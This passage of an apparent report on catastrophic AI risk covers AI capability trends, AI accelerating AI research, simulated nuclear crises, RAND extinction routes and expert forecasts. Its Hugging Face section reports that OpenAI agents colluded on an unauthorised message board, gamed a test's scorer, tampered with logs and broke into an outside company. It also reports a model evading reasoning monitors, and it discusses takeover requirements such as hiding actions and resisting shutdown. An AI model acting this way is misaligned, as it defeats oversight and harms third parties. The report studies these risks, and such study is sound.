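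METR estimated the time horizon at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and at 16 hours or more for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in early 2026. METR had too few long tasks to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, describes METR's attempt to address this. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The systems kept improving exponentially at some tasks but were weaker where the work needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

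A system with a long time horizon can still be unreliable. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Mythos Preview's success rate at 80 per cent on tasks of about 4 hours. That fits a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours if β, the slope of the success curve, is 1. On the same curve, the system would reach 99 per cent success only on tasks that take a person less than ten minutes.

The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 16 hours might really be 7 or 37. If horizons double every four months, such an error equals about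 five months of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Some of the early growth in horizons was therefore easier to achieve than it looked, and the later growth was harder.

Another research organisation, Epoch AI, combines many tests into one index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, it has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to a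 doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. By that rule, the two rates imply a doubling every 4.3 and 3.7 months, close to METR's figure. But METR and Epoch AI both rely heavily on tasks that a computer can mark. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it has found is mostly in programming and mathematics, and may not extend to work that is harder to check.

Naam compares the Epoch index with real work inside AI companies. He calculates that agents can handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80 per cent success, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools. The task length implied by the Epoch index is 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure. If the OpenAI figure doubled every four months, it would take 20 months to reach the length that the index implies today. Naam finds that it grew much more slowly than forecast between June and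 October.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents in October therefore did better than agents in March had done on tasks half as long, although some of the gain may come from staff choosing different tasks to delegate. The results look more favourable for AI because they count tasks that agents finish only some of the time. Occasional success is useful to a researcher who can discard the failures, but an organisation that wants to leave agents unsupervised needs them to succeed almost every time, and progress towards that level of reliability has been slower.

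### Whether AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. The figure calls for caution because Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. It also doesn't measure how fast the research is done, since a company could hand a quarter of its research to AI without finishing any sooner.

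Anthropic at first found no sustained doubling in the pace of its work. METR was less sure. It agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and saw test scores for models it had not released, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes their caveat that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. The main public evidence is Anthropic's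 version of the Epoch index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called that figure very uncertain. If the figure is correct, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

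Anthropic's employees reported much larger effects. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those using the best internal model thought on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, and in May it had already criticised the company for relying on a staff survey. Yet a twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with a doubling for the company. If AI made 55 per cent of the work twelve times faster and did not speed up the rest, all the work together would go only about twice as fast, because the other 45 per cent would take up most of the time.

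There are several reasons to doubt that AI has doubled the pace of the whole field. Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of its acceleration. METR itself says that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster. OpenAI's rate of 16.4 points a year is only 17 per cent above Epoch's figure of 14.

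METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the start that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the matter. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster too. That may well be true, but the public is left relying on the judgement of METR, which depends on Anthropic for access.

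People still do the parts of AI research that seem hardest to automate. OpenAI's agents succeed at 79 per cent of tasks that involve monitoring a training run, but at only 25 per cent of those that involve writing code to run finished models. Its researchers credit people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Even so, thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI classed GPT-6.2 Astra as its first released model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement.

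There is good evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research, but much less evidence about how far the process will go. A runaway would require the pace to keep rising as the models improved. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but said its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

### The attack on Hugging Face

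Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, with each agent running in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what happened. Two of the investigators were from METR and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They worked at OpenAI for a total of six days before writing their account.

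Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had found a general way to cheat in the test, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings. They then spent days working together to make the scoring system accept the cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*. At least one agent declined to take part and described the activity as malicious.

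According to The Decoder, OpenAI at first reported that the agents had broken in to steal the test answers. METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. It then moved to contain them.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, and that a malicious software package from one model had run on 15 systems. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

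These incidents support modest versions of two premises of the takeover argument. The agents pursued a high score in a way their developers had not intended, and they sought access to other systems to help them do so. They also cooperated on a large scale, which makes it less likely that AI systems would reliably keep one another in check. But according to the investigators, the agents were pursuing a test score, and an agent that cheats in a test need not have any plan for afterwards. One investigator, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last.

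Later tests may give less warning. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising a test than GPT-6 Astra did, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

### AI advice in a biology laboratory

AI could also contribute to a catastrophe by helping people cause one. The research organisation Active Site examined part of this risk in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). It randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models or with only the internet, and gave them laboratory tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic material.

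Few people in either group completed the core tasks. About four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with about five without it (6.6 per cent). The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 68.8 per cent succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without AI, though chance could explain a difference of that size. Pooling the tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold improvement with AI, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.62.

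The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists. So few participants succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a smaller effect on the whole sequence of tasks. It also tested beginners, and a trained biologist might gain more from advice on a single difficult step. The models have improved a great deal since then.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

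For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model could announce one intention and then do something else, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in a regional war. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model chose to give way, even when it was losing, and threats led to escalation more often than compliance. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive under a deadline. This is worrying because lack of time is one of the main reasons a government might let a machine advise it in a crisis.

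The games had no human players, so they don't show whether people would have been more careful under the same rules. Twenty-one games are also a small sample, and a model playing a fictional leader may follow the conventions of war stories and strategy textbooks. The results are a strong reason not to give such models authority over nuclear weapons. But they can't be used to estimate the chance of a nuclear war, which depends on whether any government would give models that authority.

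### Compared with ordinary software outages

Ordinary software faults have done far more visible damage than any of these incidents. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion. In July 2022 a failed update at the Canadian telecommunications company Rogers cut off more than 12 million customers for much of a day and stopped card payments and some emergency calls.

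Civil order easily survived both outages. Anthropic's 15 affected systems are far fewer than the 8.5 million affected by the CrowdStrike outage, and no known AI incident has interrupted a country's payments, power or policing. Carlsmith's fourth step requires more than $1 trillion of damage, about 185 times Parametrix's estimate for the CrowdStrike outage.

The comparison is less reassuring about how quickly people can respond. CrowdStrike withdrew its update after 78 minutes, but technicians then had to repair many of the computers by hand. OpenAI did not trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents until a week after the attack ended. Agents can also change their approach when something blocks them, unlike a faulty update, which stays the same while engineers work on it. The damage agents could do depends heavily on what they can reach, and the CrowdStrike outage shows that a single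 trusted supplier can reach millions of computers at once.

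## Scenario studies of how the dangers combine

A drought can help start a war, and a war can destroy the factories that make computer chips. A superintelligence might prevent either disaster or cause both. Because war, pandemic, ecological failure and AI affect one another, researchers use scenarios (step-by-step accounts of possible futures) to work out how one could lead to another.

### Three futures without a singularity

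In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) imagined an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which superintelligence never arrives and elderly enthusiasts in retirement homes are still asking in 2040 where the singularity is. In this scenario, programmers can't make good use of faster computers. Huge software projects fail, demand for better chips dries up, and hardware stops improving.

Vinge described three futures that could follow. In "A Return to MADness", environmental stress pushes countries back into the nuclear confrontation of the Cold War, when each side relied on its ability to destroy the other. One afternoon they fire their weapons, and the survivors slowly die out. In "The Golden Age", population settles peacefully at about 3 billion, and people who expect to live for centuries take more care of the future. In "The Wheel of Time", which Vinge thought the most probable of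 the three, civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers.

The extinction in the first future is doubtful, since roughly a billion people survive even the largest simulated nuclear winter. But the scenario is a useful reminder that the older dangers remain if nobody builds superintelligence, and that a singularity might have relieved the environmental stress that leads to the war. Vinge still considered a singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. He gave no probabilities for the alternatives, and said people know almost nothing about cycles of collapse and recovery because they have only one civilisation to observe. This was partly why he wanted self-sufficient settlements in space, which could learn from one another's disasters.

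### RAND's search for a route to extinction

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. The paper's lead author, Michael Vermeer, worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then tried to disprove this. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

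"On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence", a 2025 RAND report, found no plausible way for an AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. The world has more than 12,000 warheads, but even if an AI fired them all at the places with the most fuel to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland with radiation.

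The team found pathogens harder to dismiss as a cause of extinction. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave about 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of engineered pathogens might come close to killing everyone it reached, but isolated communities would shut themselves off, so to cause extinction the AI would have to find and kill the people in them. The team could not say whether this was likely to succeed, but could not rule it out.

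The third route was deliberate heating of the planet. Ordinary climate change would leave people somewhere to live, if only near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. Releasing a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic the world makes in a year, would leave nowhere habitable. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but adds that AI's role is unclear. So the hypothesis came closest to failing on a route that people might be able to follow without AI.

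To succeed by any route, the team concluded, an AI would need four things:

1. the objective of causing human extinction;
2. control of key physical systems, such as chemical plants or weapons;
3. the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
4. the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed early forms of unauthorised access and concealment, but none of them could have kept a power station running. This dependence on people is a serious obstacle to extinction by plague,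 because a disease that killed the electricity workers would also cut off power to the AI's computers.

The team examined the routes separately, but The Sociable quotes its warning that an attacker might combine them. A pathogen would not need to be as lethal if nuclear weapons then destroyed the places where people survived. Killing everyone would still be difficult. If a disease killed 99 per cent of humanity, each of 12,000 warheads would have to kill almost 7,000 of the 80 million survivors. Many of them would be scattered, so a large share would have to die of hunger instead. The report also notes that a small surviving population would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

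### Control first, extinction later

Critics of the study object that an AI would not need to kill everyone quickly. It could first gain lasting control, then kill people at any pace and by any means. Conquerors usually need to kill very few people. In May 1940, German bombers killed roughly a thousand people in Rotterdam, and the Dutch army, defending a country of about nine million, surrendered within a day.

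This objection weakens two of the four requirements. An AI that nobody could overrule would have little need for secrecy, and it could keep people working in its power stations until it had machines to replace them. But the critics still have to explain how the AI would win and keep control, which is the hard part of the takeover argument. Germany controlled the Netherlands for five years, until outside armies ended the occupation. No outside army could reverse a takeover of the whole world, so the objection is strongest if the AI seizes control everywhere at once.

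### Disasters that share a cause

Sienicki and Sienicki study the same problem by asking which safeguards would have to fail. In their analysis, several systems can fail together in two ways. A shared weakness can disable them all, as when hospitals and power companies rely on the same faulty AI model. Or one failure can cause another, as when a power cut disables the phones that repair crews need. Using different suppliers protects against a shared weakness, while backup generators help stop a failure from spreading. Switching off the AI may help in either case, but it can't undo what people and other machines have already done on its advice.

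Links between dangers matter even if they leave the chance of each unchanged, because they can make two disasters more likely to happen together, and a society that could recover from either one might not recover from both. Suppose a major war and a severe pandemic each have a 2 per cent chance of happening in a decade. If they are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 2,500. If a war raises the chance of a pandemic to 20 per cent, the chance of both is 1 in 250, even though the overall chance of each is still 2 per cent.

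Sienicki and Sienicki's formula separates disaster from failed recovery, which helps to avoid misjudging safeguards. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, with 9 points from disasters that people would recover from and 1 point from disasters that they would not. A new safeguard prevents two-thirds of the recoverable disasters. The chance of catastrophe falls to 4 per cent, but the chance of recovering from one also falls, from 90 to 75 per cent. Anyone who looked only at recovery would think the safeguard had made things worse.

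### How AI could cause a war or a plague

*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier RAND study, compared six hazards for the US government at the request of Congress. It found that AI amplifies the risks from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and also poses dangers of its own.

The 2025 RAND report describes three ways this could happen with nuclear weapons. A government might deliberately give AI a part in launch decisions. False information, such as propaganda about an enemy or faked radar data, might persuade leaders that they had to strike. Or an AI might gain unauthorised control of the weapons or the systems around them. The first two need no superintelligence, and in Kenneth Payne's simulated crises, present-day language models readily used tactical nuclear weapons. Sienicki and Sienicki add that automated systems on opposing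 sides could react to each other faster than people could check what was happening. AI could also contribute to a pandemic by helping somebody make a pathogen.

AI could also cause a war before anyone finished building a superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states already have reasons to sabotage a rival's most threatening AI projects and the means to do so, such as cyberattacks. They expect the threat of sabotage to hold everyone back, much as the threat of retaliation discouraged nuclear war, and call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". They say they are not recommending attacks, and think the arrangement could prevent escalation if states maintained it carefully.

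*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that a balance in which countries restrain each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage would be stable. Each country would have to be able to see its rivals' projects and damage them. That is feasible while training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but it may not remain so. Security would also have to be good enough to keep AI models away from terrorists and criminals, yet weak enough for foreign governments to get in. A country that expected to lose sight of a rival's project would have a reason to attack before that happened.

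In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor to stop Iraq from building a bomb. No wider war followed, but Iraq then pursued nuclear weapons in secret. This suggests that a preventive attack can stay limited but can also drive a project into secrecy. The precedent is less reassuring for rivalry over AI, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

### How other disasters could affect AI

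A war could delay superintelligence or bring it closer. The most advanced chips come from a small number of factories, many of them in Taiwan, and replacing those factories would take years. A nuclear war or a pandemic that stopped electricity supplies would halt AI research. But a government that feared defeat might use an AI system before anyone had finished testing it. The United States rushed to build the atomic bomb during the war because it feared Germany would build one first.

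Scarcity could either reduce or increase the danger from AI. Shortages of power or money would slow AI research, but a government facing hunger might hand more decisions to machines in the hope of managing supplies better. A smaller disaster may therefore increase the danger by making people less cautious, while a much larger one may remove it for a time by destroying the AI industry.

AI could also protect people from the other dangers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers the argument that if superintelligence shares human aims, people can leave most other problems for it to solve. It might design vaccines within days or find cheaper sources of clean energy. But superintelligence can't help with disasters that happen before it exists, or with the power-sharing agreements that MacAskill and Moorhouse want in place beforehand. Defence can also be harder than attack. Sotos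 (2021) points out in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* that a vaccine, unlike a weapon, has to be safe, and that a disease can spread widely before anyone has made and distributed a vaccine.

### Whether to wait

If superintelligence could cause a catastrophe but also prevent others, the best time to build it depends on how the two effects compare. Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development because people care a great deal about its likely benefits. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI laboratories more open and spreading power among more companies and countries.

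*The AI Dilemma* (2024), by the economist Charles Jones, weighs faster economic growth against the risk of extinction. The result depends heavily on how much people value extra income once they are rich. Suppose a year of life at today's income is worth 6 units, and AI would multiply income by x. If every doubling of income adds the same value, a year is then worth 6 + ln(x). If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, it is worth 7 − 1/x. The gamble is worthwhile if the risk of extinction is below 1 − 6/(new value of a year).

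Under the first formula, a tenfold rise in income justifies a risk of human extinction of up to 28 per cent, compared with 13 per cent under the second. If income became infinite, as in a true finite-time singularity, any risk short of certainty would be justified under the first formula, but only a risk of up to 14 per cent under the second.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers longer lives as well as higher incomes, and counts only the interests of people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone now living will otherwise die. If they could expect 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, launching it would raise their average life expectancy even at a 97 per cent risk of killing everyone. Bostrom does not claim that such a risk is acceptable, because this calculation leaves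 a great deal out. The same arithmetic would justify killing 97 per cent of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years.

The best length of time to delay launching superintelligence depends heavily on whether the aim is to serve humanity as a whole or people now alive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that launching today would carry a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that safety research cuts that risk by a tenth each year. During the delay, other dangers carry a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of catastrophe, and each person also has a 1 per cent yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes. A successful launch would end all these dangers.

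| Years of delay | Risk at launch | Chance that humanity avoids catastrophe | Chance that a person alive now sees a safe launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 7 | 9.6% | 90% | 84% |
| 14 | 4.6% | 94% | 82% |
| 30 | 0.8% | 96% | 71% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 95% | 57% |

The best delay is about 30 years for humanity and about seven for a person alive now. Launching at once is the worst option in the table for humanity, but it is better for the individual than waiting 30 years. If rivalry over AI raised the yearly chance of catastrophe from other dangers to 1 per cent during the wait, the best delay for humanity would fall to about eight years, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe would be at most 84 per cent. A treaty that made waiting safer would therefore make a longer wait worthwhile.

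In Bostrom's models, the best strategy is often to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before full deployment, which makes sense if researchers learn most about safety from the finished system. According to Import AI (2026), he finds that when the initial risk is low, it is best to launch as soon as possible, or after a couple of months if safety work is going exceptionally fast. But a pause just before full deployment would come when the leading country was closest to superintelligence and its rivals had the most reason to attack. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

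Models of this kind are also easy to get wrong. *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (TomHoulden, 2024) extended Jones's model to calculate the best length for a pause. In August 2025 TomHoulden reported that an error in his code had affected the results, and that the corrected version favours a pause in some cases.

### Would a man-made plague come first?

In the example, other dangers carry a yearly risk of only 0.1 per cent, but Sotos, a doctor and retired US Air Force colonel, argues that the risk from biotechnology alone could be so high that superintelligence would add little to it. An intelligence can do harm only through the things it controls, such as weapons, laboratories and networks. People already control these, and they also have software that is superhuman at a single task, such as predicting how proteins fold. He therefore expects that a person with such software could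 start a civilisation-ending plague before a superintelligence could.

His calculation starts with N people who are able to end civilisation, each with the same yearly probability P of doing so. If they act independently, the time by which there is an even chance that one of them has done it is about

0.69 / (N × P) years

With 3,000 such people and a P of one in a million, that time is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence with the same P would shorten it by only 28 days.

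A superintelligence could, however, be more likely than one biologist to end civilisation. Sotos also considers a superintelligence with a 5 per cent chance of ending civilisation each year, which he regards as a generous figure. He compares this to giving 50,000 more people the ability to end civilisation, and thinks that many people will have that ability before any software wants to kill us. The table shows how much sooner the chance of collapse would reach 50 per cent with such a superintelligence.

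| People able to end civilisation | Without superintelligence | With superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 231 years | 13 years |
| 30,000 | 23 years | 8.5 years |
| 180,000 | 3.9 years | 3.0 years |

Superintelligence matters in every row except the last. Sotos's figure of 180,000 comes from the number of people who published at least five papers involving genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If they had all been able to cause such a plague, the chance of getting from 2015 to 2026 without one would have been about 14 per cent. This suggests that far fewer people have the ability, or that they are much less likely to use it, though it doesn't rule the figure out. The trial in which AI failed to help most novices with laboratory work also suggests that publishing papers is a poor measure of who could make a weapon.

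The assumption of independence is also doubtful. A war could make many people more willing to release a pathogen at the same time, and one AI system could give thousands of them the same skill they had lacked. A superintelligence might also change the other probabilities by helping attackers or protecting everyone from them. The calculation also treats every collapse alike, whether or not people could recover from it.

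It isn't certain that a biotechnological disaster would come first, either. Sotos reasons that software with superhuman skill in biology must come before superintelligence, because a superintelligence needs that skill. But a general system could acquire it at the same time as its other skills. His practical advice is sound whichever comes first, because better control of laboratories, weapons and networks would protect against both dangerous people and dangerous machines.

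### Paths and frequencies

The 2024 assessment by Willis and colleagues shows how much the evidence behind these scenarios varies.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid 3 km across | About once in 10 million years | Geological record and telescope observations |
| Supervolcano | About once in 15,000 years | Geological record, with gaps |
| Warming above 4°C | Below 1 per cent | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades |
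| Nuclear war this century | From negligible to above 80 per cent | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
| Severe pandemic | No single figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for engineered ones |
| AI catastrophe | Deeply uncertain | Few data and little rigorous modelling |

Geologists can use craters and layers of ash to estimate how often impacts and eruptions occur, but there is no such record of losing control to a superintelligence. A detailed scenario can't replace one. If a story has five steps and each has an even chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about a 3 per cent chance of happening as written. Adding details makes it more vivid but less likely. The total risk is higher than 3 per cent because other sequences could lead to the same outcome. RAND studied three routes to extinction, but a superintelligence might find others.

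One sound scenario is enough to refute a claim that something is impossible. The RAND team used its scenario of deliberate heating this way. Scenarios can also reveal a step that many paths to disaster share. A terrorist, a hostile government and a rogue AI might all need to buy made-to-order DNA, so a supplier that checks its orders can obstruct all three, even if nobody knows which is most likely to try.

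## Expert estimates of the probabilities

There are no past superintelligences from which to calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe, so researchers have to ask people for their judgement. One group's estimate for AI can't fairly be compared with another group's estimate for nuclear war, because the groups may differ in temperament, how they define a catastrophe and how far ahead they look. The useful comparisons come from people who judged several dangers on the same scale.

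In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom informally surveyed people at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent from superintelligent AI, about 2 per cent from pandemics and 1 per cent from nuclear war. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. Ord's figures are one person's judgements, but they can be compared with one another.

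### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The institute recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The superforecasters had a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts, mostly about politics and economics.

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) describes a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters and experts first made forecasts alone, then discussed them online within their own type. The organisers next merged groups of superforecasters with groups of experts, and finally showed everyone the arguments of other groups. Participants could revise their forecasts at each stage, and typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

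The organisers could not reward anyone for correctly predicting extinction, so they promised prizes for accuracy on questions that would be settled by 2024 or 2030. For later dates, they rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say.

A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The table gives the median estimates for 2100. The figures for AI come from an EA Forum post, those for pathogens from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, and the totals from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

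| Danger | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.1% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The superforecasters' figures are a better basis for comparing the dangers than the experts' figures, because largely the same superforecasters judged every danger. The expert figures for each danger come from specialists in it, about 30 people for AI, 13 for nuclear weapons and only seven for pathogens. The organisers also asked about pathogens in a separate survey without discussion, because talking about them might have produced dangerous ideas.

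Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. Dividing their median estimate for extinction by their median for catastrophe suggests, roughly, that they expected about 18 per cent of AI catastrophes to end in extinction, compared with 2 per cent of nuclear ones. Like the RAND team, they doubted that nuclear weapons could reach everyone.

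The table has no row for ecological failure. The superforecasters' estimates for the four listed dangers add up to about 8 per cent, which leaves roughly one percentage point of their total for everything else, although medians need not add up exactly. The definition also captures sudden disasters better than slow ones. A decline in harvests that killed a fifth of humanity over forty years might never count as a catastrophe, because too few people would die in any five-year period.

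*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed anyone's mind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a later project with 22 participants, in which people worried about AI gave a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from it by 2100, while sceptics gave 0.12 per cent.

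Clancy asks whether society should speed up science if doing so would also let terrorists engineer viruses sooner, and his answer depends on whose estimates he uses. With the superforecasters' estimates, the benefits of faster science outweigh the danger unless the long-run future is worth an enormous amount. With the experts' estimates, in one version of his model, the danger outweighs the benefits if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare.

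### The 2026 panel

The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The institute has since started a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the panel launched with 339 experts, who spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, far less time than the tournament required.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of the panel's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, shortly before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The survey kept the threshold of 10 per cent of humanity dying within five years, but asked for separate estimates under slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid scenario it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

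| Median expert estimate | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk | About 30% | 67% |

The same experts put the risk from all causes at 15 per cent by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. In that case they considered AI more dangerous than everything else combined, but they thought the other dangers together were greater if progress is slow. The ranking of AI against war, pandemic and ecological failure therefore depends largely on how fast AI is expected to progress.

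The estimates also depend on how forecasters classify disasters with more than one cause. If a terrorist used AI to design a virus, some forecasters would count the deaths as an AI catastrophe and others as a pandemic. Those who attributed most of the risk to AI argued that it was becoming involved in nearly every way a disaster could happen.

An overall estimate needs a probability for each kind of progress. If rapid progress had a one in four chance and slow progress were the only alternative, the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 would be 4 per cent. An earlier survey's figure of 23 per cent for rapid progress by 2030 was a forecast of what share of the panel would later say that the rapid scenario fitted best, not the probability of rapid progress. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute reworded the result after critics pointed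 this out.

### What AI researchers say

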